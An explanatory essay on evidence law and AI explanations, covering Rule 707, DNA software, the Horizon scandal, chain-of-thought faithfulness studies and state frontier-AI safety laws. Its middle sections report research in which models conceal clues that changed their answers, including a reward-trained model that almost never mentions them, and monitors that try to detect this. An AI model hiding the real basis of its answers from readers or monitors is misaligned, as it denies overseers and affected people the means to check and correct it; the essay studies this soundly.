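An expert cannot help much if nobody understands how the machine reached its answer. Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the committee, raised this problem in 2024, saying that such a machine might still be reliable but that the traditional *Daubert* analysis would not work for it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*.

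The committee addressed this in the explanatory note to Rule 707, which it tentatively approved in November 2025. Under the note, if nobody can explain the process, the court should "in most cases" find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by showing how the developers trained the machine and by producing evidence, such as validation studies, that its error rate is low.

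In January 2026 a judge on the Standing Committee, which supervises the evidence committee, asked how a jury could hear such output with no explanation of how the machine had produced it. The judge found the idea troubling when someone's liberty was at stake. Capra replied that such cases would be rare, but that excluding the evidence every time would be a big step. He compared the machine to a sniffer dog. Nobody knows how the dog reaches its conclusion, but a court can learn that the dog was properly trained and has been right 800 times.

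The value of that record depends partly on arithmetic. If the dog's true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 800 trials is $(1-p)^{800}$. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{800} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/800} \approx 0.0037.$$

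A dog that has never been wrong in testing could still be wrong about once in 270 searches.

That figure includes every kind of error, but a defendant cares about false alerts, which can occur only in trials with nothing to find. If the trainers hid drugs in 600 of the 800 trials, the other 200 show only that the false-alert rate is at most about 1.5 per cent. Suppose the dog then checks 1,000 cars, of which 10 contain drugs. If it finds all 10 and gives false alerts at that rate, it also alerts to about 15 of the 990 clean cars, so most of its alerts are wrong.

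Face recognition has the same problem on a larger scale. A program that wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000 will produce about 100 false matches when it searches a million photographs. Capra's example was a face match that other evidence confirmed. Such confirmation helps more if it is independent, such as a fingerprint, than if a witness picks the same man from a line-up, because the software selects people who look like the culprit.

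A detection dog's record in trials also applies only to similar conditions. In 2011, Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 dog teams search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives, after leading the handlers to believe that some were there. The handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches. A perfect score in trials where the handler has no expectations would not have predicted these false alerts.

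Courts also use the two kinds of evidence differently. Police mostly use a drug dog's alert to justify a search, which then shows whether the dog was right. When a jury hears that software matched the defendant's face, there may be no later search to expose a mistake. This difference supports the judge's worry about liberty, but it is as much a reason to demand better tests as to demand an explanation.

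Legal scholars disagree about whether transparency or validity matters more. According to excerpts in the committee's papers, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method and not just its results, so courts should exclude conclusions that nobody can trace. They describe a program that learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the pictures. It would score perfectly on any test whose horse pictures carried the tag.

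Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept independent testing in place of an explanation. They quote the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether to trust an untested aircraft that comes with a detailed explanation of its safety or one that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation. Completing 100 flights safely rules out only crash rates above about 3 per cent, and no airline would tolerate a 3 per cent rate, though most people would still choose the second aircraft. Feigenson and Carney found no published tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

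Explanation and testing are partly complementary. Someone who knows that the program relies on the copyright tag knows to test it on pictures without one. If nobody can say what the program relies on, testers have to guess which conditions matter and need a much wider range of tests to justify the same confidence.

### Why the draft stalled

The committee received more than 70 written comments, 59 of them on Rule 707. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some lawyers feared that it would cover faxes and emails. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the rule but wanted it to require an expert every time. It pointed out that the documents describing a police tool often come from the company that sells it.

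The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. It argued that the rule was premature because there were only a handful of actual cases, and that existing rules were sufficient. It also found the terms vague and the provisions on advance notice inadequate, and worried that a party might need one expert to vouch for the AI and another to interpret the result. It warned that parties might litigate strategically because a ruling on one tool could affect later cases.

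The claim that existing rules are enough is hard to accept because the rules on authenticity and prejudice have little to do with accuracy. The last objection could count in the rule's favour, since one thorough examination of a widely used tool would help many defendants who could not afford their own. The department's argument about timing is stronger. Several civil lawyers had never seen AI evidence without an expert, though federal public defenders said they already had.

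On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Members preferred a revised draft, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and drops the exemption for simple instruments. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the court could rely on other proof. Under the revised note, validation studies can still make unexplained output admissible, and judges should also consider whether outsiders have evaluated the system and can get access to it.

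Members wanted AI specialists and trial lawyers to examine this draft first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider a draft on deepfakes and whether this rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that even in May, the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

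### Software for DNA mixtures

Courts have faced a similar problem for years with software that interprets mixed DNA. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from three or four people. The laboratory measures genetic variants at about 20 places in the genome, but the contributors' variants overlap, and some may be too faint to register. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate how well each of many possible combinations of contributors explains the measurements.

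The result is a *likelihood ratio*. Let $E$ be the measurements and $g$ the defendant's DNA profile. The program compares how probable the measurements are if the defendant contributed with how probable they are if an unknown person did. If $P(h)$ is the share of the population with profile $h$, then

$$\text{LR}(g) = \frac{P(E \mid g)}{\sum_h P(h)\,P(E \mid h)}.$$

A ratio of one million means that the measurements are a million times more probable if the defendant contributed than if he did not, which is different from a one-in-a-million chance that he is innocent.

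Nobody can look up the true ratio for a sample, so testers need an indirect check. If the program's model is right, the average ratio across randomly chosen people is

$$\sum_g P(g)\,\text{LR}(g) = \frac{\sum_g P(g)\,P(E \mid g)}{\sum_h P(h)\,P(E \mid h)} = 1.$$

If a DNA program's scores for random people average no more than one, at most one person in $k$ can score $k$ or more. Testers can check this by mixing DNA from known people, comparing the mixture with the DNA of people who did not contribute, and counting how many score highly. If one in 500 scores 10,000 or more, the program is overstating the evidence.

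This check has the same limit as the dog's record. If none of 10,000 independent comparisons produces a high ratio, the true rate could still be about one in 3,300. A claim of one in a million therefore depends on the model being right well beyond what those tests covered.

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published a report on forensic methods. It distinguished *foundational validity*, meaning that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, from *validity as applied*, meaning that the examiner used the method reliably in the particular case. The first corresponds to the "reliable principles and methods" of Rule 702 and the second to its "reliable application". The council considered DNA-mixture software promising but found it foundationally valid only within a limited range, such as mixtures of three people in which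 the minor contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. The developers disputed that limit and later published tests on more complex mixtures.

The distinction mattered in a New York murder trial the same year. TrueAllele gave no support for a link between the defendant, Oral Hillary, and DNA from under the victim's fingernails, while STRmix produced a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of a link. Both programs had been tested in validation studies. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory that had processed the sample had not done its own validation, and Hillary was acquitted.

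### Access to the source code

*State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal, concerned access to TrueAllele's source code. Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett over a fatal shooting in Jersey City and relied on a TrueAllele analysis of DNA from a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code so they could challenge the program before the judge decided whether to admit the results. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, objected that the code was a trade secret and that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable.

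The appeals court ordered the state to provide the code under a protective order, which limits who can see it and how they can use it. The judges reasoned that a sound scientific method does not help if the program implements it incorrectly. They told trial courts to consider whether the defence has a rational basis for its request, how specific the request is, and how to protect the company's secrets. The ruling gave Pickett a kind of access that Loomis never had, since Loomis could not see the weights behind his risk score, but it did not decide whether TrueAllele is reliable.

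The company's argument has some force. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and reading them would not show how often the program gives a misleading result. Testing it on known samples is a more direct way to find out. But tests can easily miss a fault that occurs only in unusual cases. If a fault affects one sample in 500, the chance that it never appears in 300 test samples is

$$0.998^{300} \approx 0.55.$$

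Someone reading the code might find it in an afternoon.

Reviewers have found such faults in similar programs. In 2015 authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected 60 criminal cases, though the developers described the changes in the results as minor. In New York, federal judge Valerie Caproni, who later joined the evidence committee, ordered the city's medical examiner to give the defence the code of its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, found a function in the code that discarded some of the data. The laboratory, which had not disclosed the function, maintained that its effect was small and later switched to STRmix.

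The committee has left disputes over source code to the panels that write the rules on disclosure. It discussed a related factor for the Rule 707 note, whether independent researchers can get a licence to test a program. The Justice Department objected that this would count against the government's proprietary software. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, also asked whether a judge could simply accept DNA software that courts had already admitted in hundreds of cases. Roth thought a judge could not. Those hundreds of cases are much weaker evidence than the dog's 800 trials, because a court that admits a DNA result usually has no independent way to learn whether it was right.

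### Horizon and the English presumption

In England and Wales, the law has presumed since 2000 that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before that, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section because it was burdensome and because most computer errors were obvious or due to mistakes in entering data.

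Around the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the local manager, or subpostmaster, responsible. It prosecuted about 700 of them, mostly for theft or false accounting. One was Seema Misra, whose branch in Surrey appeared to be missing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about faults in the system, but the judge let the trial go ahead without it. She was pregnant when the court sent her to prison for 15 months in November 2010.

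In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single Act.

The main ground for the appeals was that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose what it should have. The presumption made these failures more harmful because it required defendants to produce evidence of faults when the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records.

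Horizon also shows why a low overall error rate can mislead a court. If few subpostmasters steal, even rare software faults can account for a large share of the shortfalls, as with the dog's false alerts. Because the Post Office prosecuted people whose accounts showed shortfalls, the errors were concentrated among the defendants. The Law Commission's assumption that errors would be obvious also failed, because a shortfall caused by a software fault looks the same as one caused by theft.

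In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed to leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, much as the American committee tried to set simple instruments apart. The consultation closed in April 2025 with the presumption still in place.

Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the subpostmasters, had already proposed an alternative in 2021 with a group of computer scientists and lawyers. The party relying on computer evidence would first have to disclose the system's known faults and how the organisation manages them. If those records gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. Under this proposal, Misra would have received Horizon's fault records before her trial, and the Post Office would have had to explain why the faults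 did not account for the missing £74,000.

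## The written reasoning of language models

Leading language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they can supply pages of reasons, whereas Horizon reported shortfalls without giving any. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, works it out by Pythagoras's theorem as $\sqrt{25+144}=13$, and adds the three sides to get 30.

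A model's written reasoning looks like ideal disclosure. It is in plain language, gives the steps in order, and comes before the answer, whereas ChatGPT had to give its verdict first when DOGE's staff used it to sort humanities grants. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, which suggests that the model uses them. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

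### Whether the text drove the answer

Written reasoning is faithful if its steps produced the answer, and correct if each step follows from the last. It can be correct without being faithful, if the model had already reached the answer and then wrote a sound argument for it. It can also be neither. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then uses 13 in the final sum without comment and gets the perimeter right. That answer cannot have come from the written steps.

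Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it passes both tests. Keeping the tests separate is useful for regulation because a reader can check only correctness from the text. Anyone who knows some geometry can check the triangle problem line by line, but to find out whether the model needed those lines, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

### Planting a clue

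The best-known method is to plant a clue in the question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a clue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the clue.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention that the clue played a part.

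The result is a rate:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the text credits the clue}}{\text{all switches to the clue's answer}}.$$

In an early experiment in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. The models then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

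Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested newer models, trained to reason at length, with six kinds of clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the clue in about 25 per cent of the cases where the clue had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in about 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the clue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate fuller disclosure. When the researchers trained a model with rewards for exploiting such clues, it learned to use them, but its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

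The largest recent test of this kind is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who put 498 questions to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The clues changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 attempts. Acknowledgement rates ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the kind of clue mattered a great deal:

| What the clue told the model | Answers changed | Clue acknowledged |
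|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models disclosed clues that looked like cheating most often and social pressure least often. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This is a problem for using written reasoning to find discrimination, because a postcode that helps to predict default may seem more like a helpful hint than a forbidden one, and so go unreported.

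These rates are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young worded the clues more explicitly. Grading the same 10,276 texts a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the clue, since a model can give a different answer on a second attempt. If a fifth of the switches were unrelated, a measured rate of 25 per cent would mean a true rate of 25 / 0.8, or about 31 per cent, which is still low.

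A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nothing misleading has been planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found that some models answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", giving a different argument each time.

### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the clue test treats an incomplete account as a false one. No paragraph can list everything that influenced a large network. They applied other tests to chains of thought that had failed the clue test. One test replaces the whole text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes, which would show that the answer depended on the text. Another makes the model "unlearn" a single reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.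 In some models, more than half of these chains of thought passed at least one of the other tests.

They also asked small models the same question many times. With the professor clue, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for clues hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answer, so lack of space seems a less likely reason for the omission in those cases.

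An applicant gets one letter, though, not 16. If each attempt has the same chance $q$ of mentioning the clue, then

$$1-(1-q)^{16} = 0.9 \quad\text{gives}\quad q \approx 0.13.$$

A model can therefore do well on the repeated test even though about seven in eight readers never learn what changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone does not make the rest of the text false. But someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which factor decided it, so an explanation that omits that factor may be as useless to them as a false one.

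Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask a more practical question: does the explanation help someone predict what the model will do next? They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, for example heart patients or employees who might resign, and collected a decision and an explanation for each. A second model then guessed how the first would decide a similar case, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

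$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or a third. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent on this measure. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger, so the models seem to have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

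Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. In one case, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose going straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose swerving. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no sign that sex mattered. But across the tests that Mayne and colleagues analysed in detail, race and sex were not the main source of misleading explanations. In predicting incomes, for example, the models described their use of education and occupation less accurately than their use of race and sex.

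It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, much like telling a borrower what would have got the loan approved. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. Young found almost no relationship between size and acknowledgement of clues, while Mayne and colleagues found a relationship with size in some families of smaller models but no clear trend among proprietary models. The studies measure different abilities, so all three results may be right.

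### What the newest system cards report

AI companies publish some of their own measurements in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what the model is doing, a looser standard than faithfulness.

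OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. The model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and in some scenarios its reasoning was less faithful than a previous model's. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's scores for unfaithful reasoning were improving in its more powerful models, but the problem remained.

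Unfaithful reasoning takes several forms, and no single test detects them all. Davies and Bearman therefore want each company to publish results from a set of tests run before and after the final stages of training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not do this. Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind does not report it systematically, so a buyer cannot tell from the published figures which company's model gives the most faithful reasons.

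### Tasks that require writing

There is good reason to expect written reasoning to reflect a model's actual work more closely on hard problems. Most people can add 5 and 12 in their heads and then give any account of how they did it, but they need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, so the paper shows work they actually did. The clues in the early experiments were closer to the easy sum, because a model can use a clue such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down.

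METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models could not solve or plausibly guess without a clue, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that hid the answer in a calculation involving the length of a Latin phrase. For each clue, they measured how confidently the model could work it out without written reasoning.

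Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard was generous, because a run passed if it showed the real steps, even if the model invented their source. In one of METR's illustrations, a model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then carries out the clue's calculation correctly. When METR required the models to say that they had used a clue, they were not reliably faithful, even with these clues. Still, a second model that saw only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not.

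METR was mostly concerned with dangerous behaviour, such as planning sabotage, which probably takes enough thought to leave traces in a model's written reasoning. That reasoning is less likely to reveal bias in credit and hiring decisions, because a model can mark someone down for a postcode or a foreign-sounding name without working anything out in writing. GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that fewer tasks require written reasoning as models improve.

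### Summaries and hidden reasoning

All these studies depend on reading the model's full reasoning, but the public often gets only the answer or a summary. Companies have plausible reasons for withholding the full text. Competitors can train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of the answer.

With a simple keyword search, Young found the clue mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A rejected applicant who received such an answer as an explanation would be reviewing text that left out the deciding factor.

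Summarising a model's reasoning can also lose information. If the reasoning mentions the deciding factor in 70 per cent of cases, and the summary keeps it in half of those, the reader sees it in only 35 per cent of cases and cannot tell whether the reasoning or the summary left it out of the rest. Even the full text may be hard to understand. When OpenAI published the reasoning of some agents that had misbehaved, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals alone.

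Davies and Bearman recommend that companies give the unsummarised reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers, with enough detail about the model's design to check whether it also reasons in other ways. Several developers gave METR the raw reasoning of their internal models for a pilot assessment in early 2026, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access for specific purposes. These arrangements would not give the text to a refused borrower. A lender that rents a model from another company may not have the full text either, in which case it could not provide it to an authority that asked why a loan was refused.

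### Proofs that a machine can check

A reader can check a mathematical proof without a faithful account of how the model found it. If every step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, even if the model guessed the argument or found it in a way it didn't describe. A *proof assistant* such as Lean automates the check. The author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small, trusted program verifies every step.

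On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT: given many conditions, each involving three on-off switches, find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies them all. Trying every setting of $n$ switches takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis held that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant $\delta > 0$ the worst cases always take at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps. Both companies' papers give an algorithm whose running time is

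$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n\,/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

This exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the algorithm eventually runs faster than $2^{\delta n}$ for every constant $\delta$. Lean verified both refutations.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but not that this is the theorem people intended. If the file's definition of running time left out some of the steps, for example, a fast algorithm would be easy to find and Lean would accept a valid proof of a worthless result, so someone has to read the definitions. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its notes that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and AI models compared the two.

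OpenAI's file differs from its paper. The theorem that Lean checked has $(\log\log n)^2$ in the exponent where the paper has $\log\log n$, which makes the guaranteed running time slower. The theorem still refutes the hypothesis, because $(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}$ also shrinks to zero. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, read the formal statement and found that it correctly states the intended result with this weaker bound (Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). He also calculated that on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, the algorithm does no better than trying every setting. The proof is valid, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from the word "refuted" that such problems had become easy in practice.

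Both files also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers described an ordinary computer. By 6 November a volunteer, Carlos Toledo, had reported checks that close this gap, according to Novaknown. He noted that whether the formal definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". The great advantage of the method is that people need to read only the statement and its definitions, which are short compared with the proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation had also appeared by late November, giving mathematicians an argument they can follow more easily.

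A bank could use the same tools to prove that its software applies its lending policy exactly as written, but the proof would not show that the policy picks out people who repay. A similar check would have caught the miscoding of cerebral palsy in the Arkansas care algorithm, if someone had first written down the correct rule. A program cannot check a model's reasoning about whether an employee is diligent or a treatment is suitable, because nobody has formally defined those terms. Most of the decisions that regulators care about therefore still need evidence from outcomes.

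### A model's rationale as an official reason

It is hard to know whether any court or regulator has accepted a model's own rationale as a sufficient reason for a decision, because an official may paste a model's paragraph into a letter without ever disclosing its source. A judge who finds the paragraph reasonable may then uphold the decision.

The main legal tests give a language model's written rationale no special standing. Even a fluent rationale satisfies neither American credit law nor the GDPR if it misdescribes what the system did. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT's one-line explanations did not help save the cancellations. The FDA comes closer to giving a rationale special standing, because one can help software pass the agency's independent-review test, but the agency does not treat it as proof that the software's advice is right.

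A model's explanation may also vary with the person it concerns. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in the person's apparent group, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. The two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average (74 for Qwen3 32B and 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B), and also in tone, certainty and reading level. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone with equal respect, did not significantly reduce the differences in style.

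The headline result is weaker than it looks because Veldanda tested whether the size of the gap was greater than zero, and any two texts differ somewhat. If explanations varied in length with a standard deviation of 25 words for reasons unrelated to group, two explanations would differ by about $2 \times 25/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 28$ words on average. The study needed a baseline comparison between two names from the same group.

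The direction of the differences is better evidence. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men, and explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians in 62 per cent of pairs. Only eight scenarios concerned religion, though. Four of the 25 comparisons of this kind looked significant, when about one would be expected to by chance. Veldanda suggests that unequal explanations could breach the spirit of Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, but Article 86 seems a more natural basis for a complaint because it gives rights to the people affected by a decision.

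For one measurement, Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision about the same person. The models returned a text in all but four cases, which failed for technical reasons. An official who has already refused an application can therefore get a model to justify the refusal, and could just as easily have got it to justify an approval.

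## Published safety frameworks of AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish explanations of why they consider a model safe enough to release. Three US states have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them.

The reasons developers give in their safety frameworks are harder to check against outcomes than a credit score is. A developer that claims its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon cannot test the claim by waiting to see whether it does. A few years without an incident would also be little evidence about the next, more capable model. Regulators and the public therefore depend on the developer's argument and the tests behind it.

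### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

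The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

The other two states reuse most of this wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it goes "a significant step further" by requiring annual independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to have a framework and to have it audited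 both begin on 1 January 2028.

| Must a large developer… | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| publish a framework? | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and an auditor checks |
| describe its compliance truthfully? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| make it adequate? | No standard | No standard | No standard |

SB 53 opens with a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the finding does not create a duty, and no later provision requires developers to take due care.

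California and New York both dropped stricter requirements. California legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's legislature went further and passed an adequacy test in the RAISE Act of June 2025, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article and omitted the prohibition. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains: a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of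 $30 million.

### An honest framework with a weak test

Suppose a company publishes a framework under which it will ask each new model 50 expert questions about making pathogens, and will release the model if it answers fewer than 45 correctly. The next model answers 44 correctly, and the company publishes that result and releases the model. Most biologists would consider this threshold reckless, but the company has followed its published framework and told the truth.

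Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its own framework. This company has done none of these things, so the Attorney General has no case against it under that law.

The ban on false or misleading statements could bring some review of validity into a disclosure law. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the company had added that its model posed a low risk, the Attorney General could argue that nobody could reasonably conclude this from 44 correct answers. But the company can avoid that argument by reporting only that the model passed the company's test.

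SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, even when their employer has broken no rule. Even with a credible warning, the Attorney General would have no power under the Act to make the company change its threshold. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the state's law and may consider requiring developers to disclose more, but the law does not expressly let it set safety thresholds.

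A developer can also weaken its own framework. It has to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days of making it, so the public may learn about a lower standard only after the company has started using it. No official has to approve the justification.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 shows that even the duty to follow a framework can depend on whether a test is valid. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear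 to have put them in place.

OpenAI answered that its framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. A company that writes its own rules can therefore also offer an interpretation under which it complied, though a court would not have to accept that interpretation.

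Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not demonstrated this ability on proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. A model can fail a proxy test because it lacks the ability or because the test is a poor substitute for long, independent work. If the tests were poor substitutes, OpenAI may have unknowingly omitted safeguards that its own framework required.

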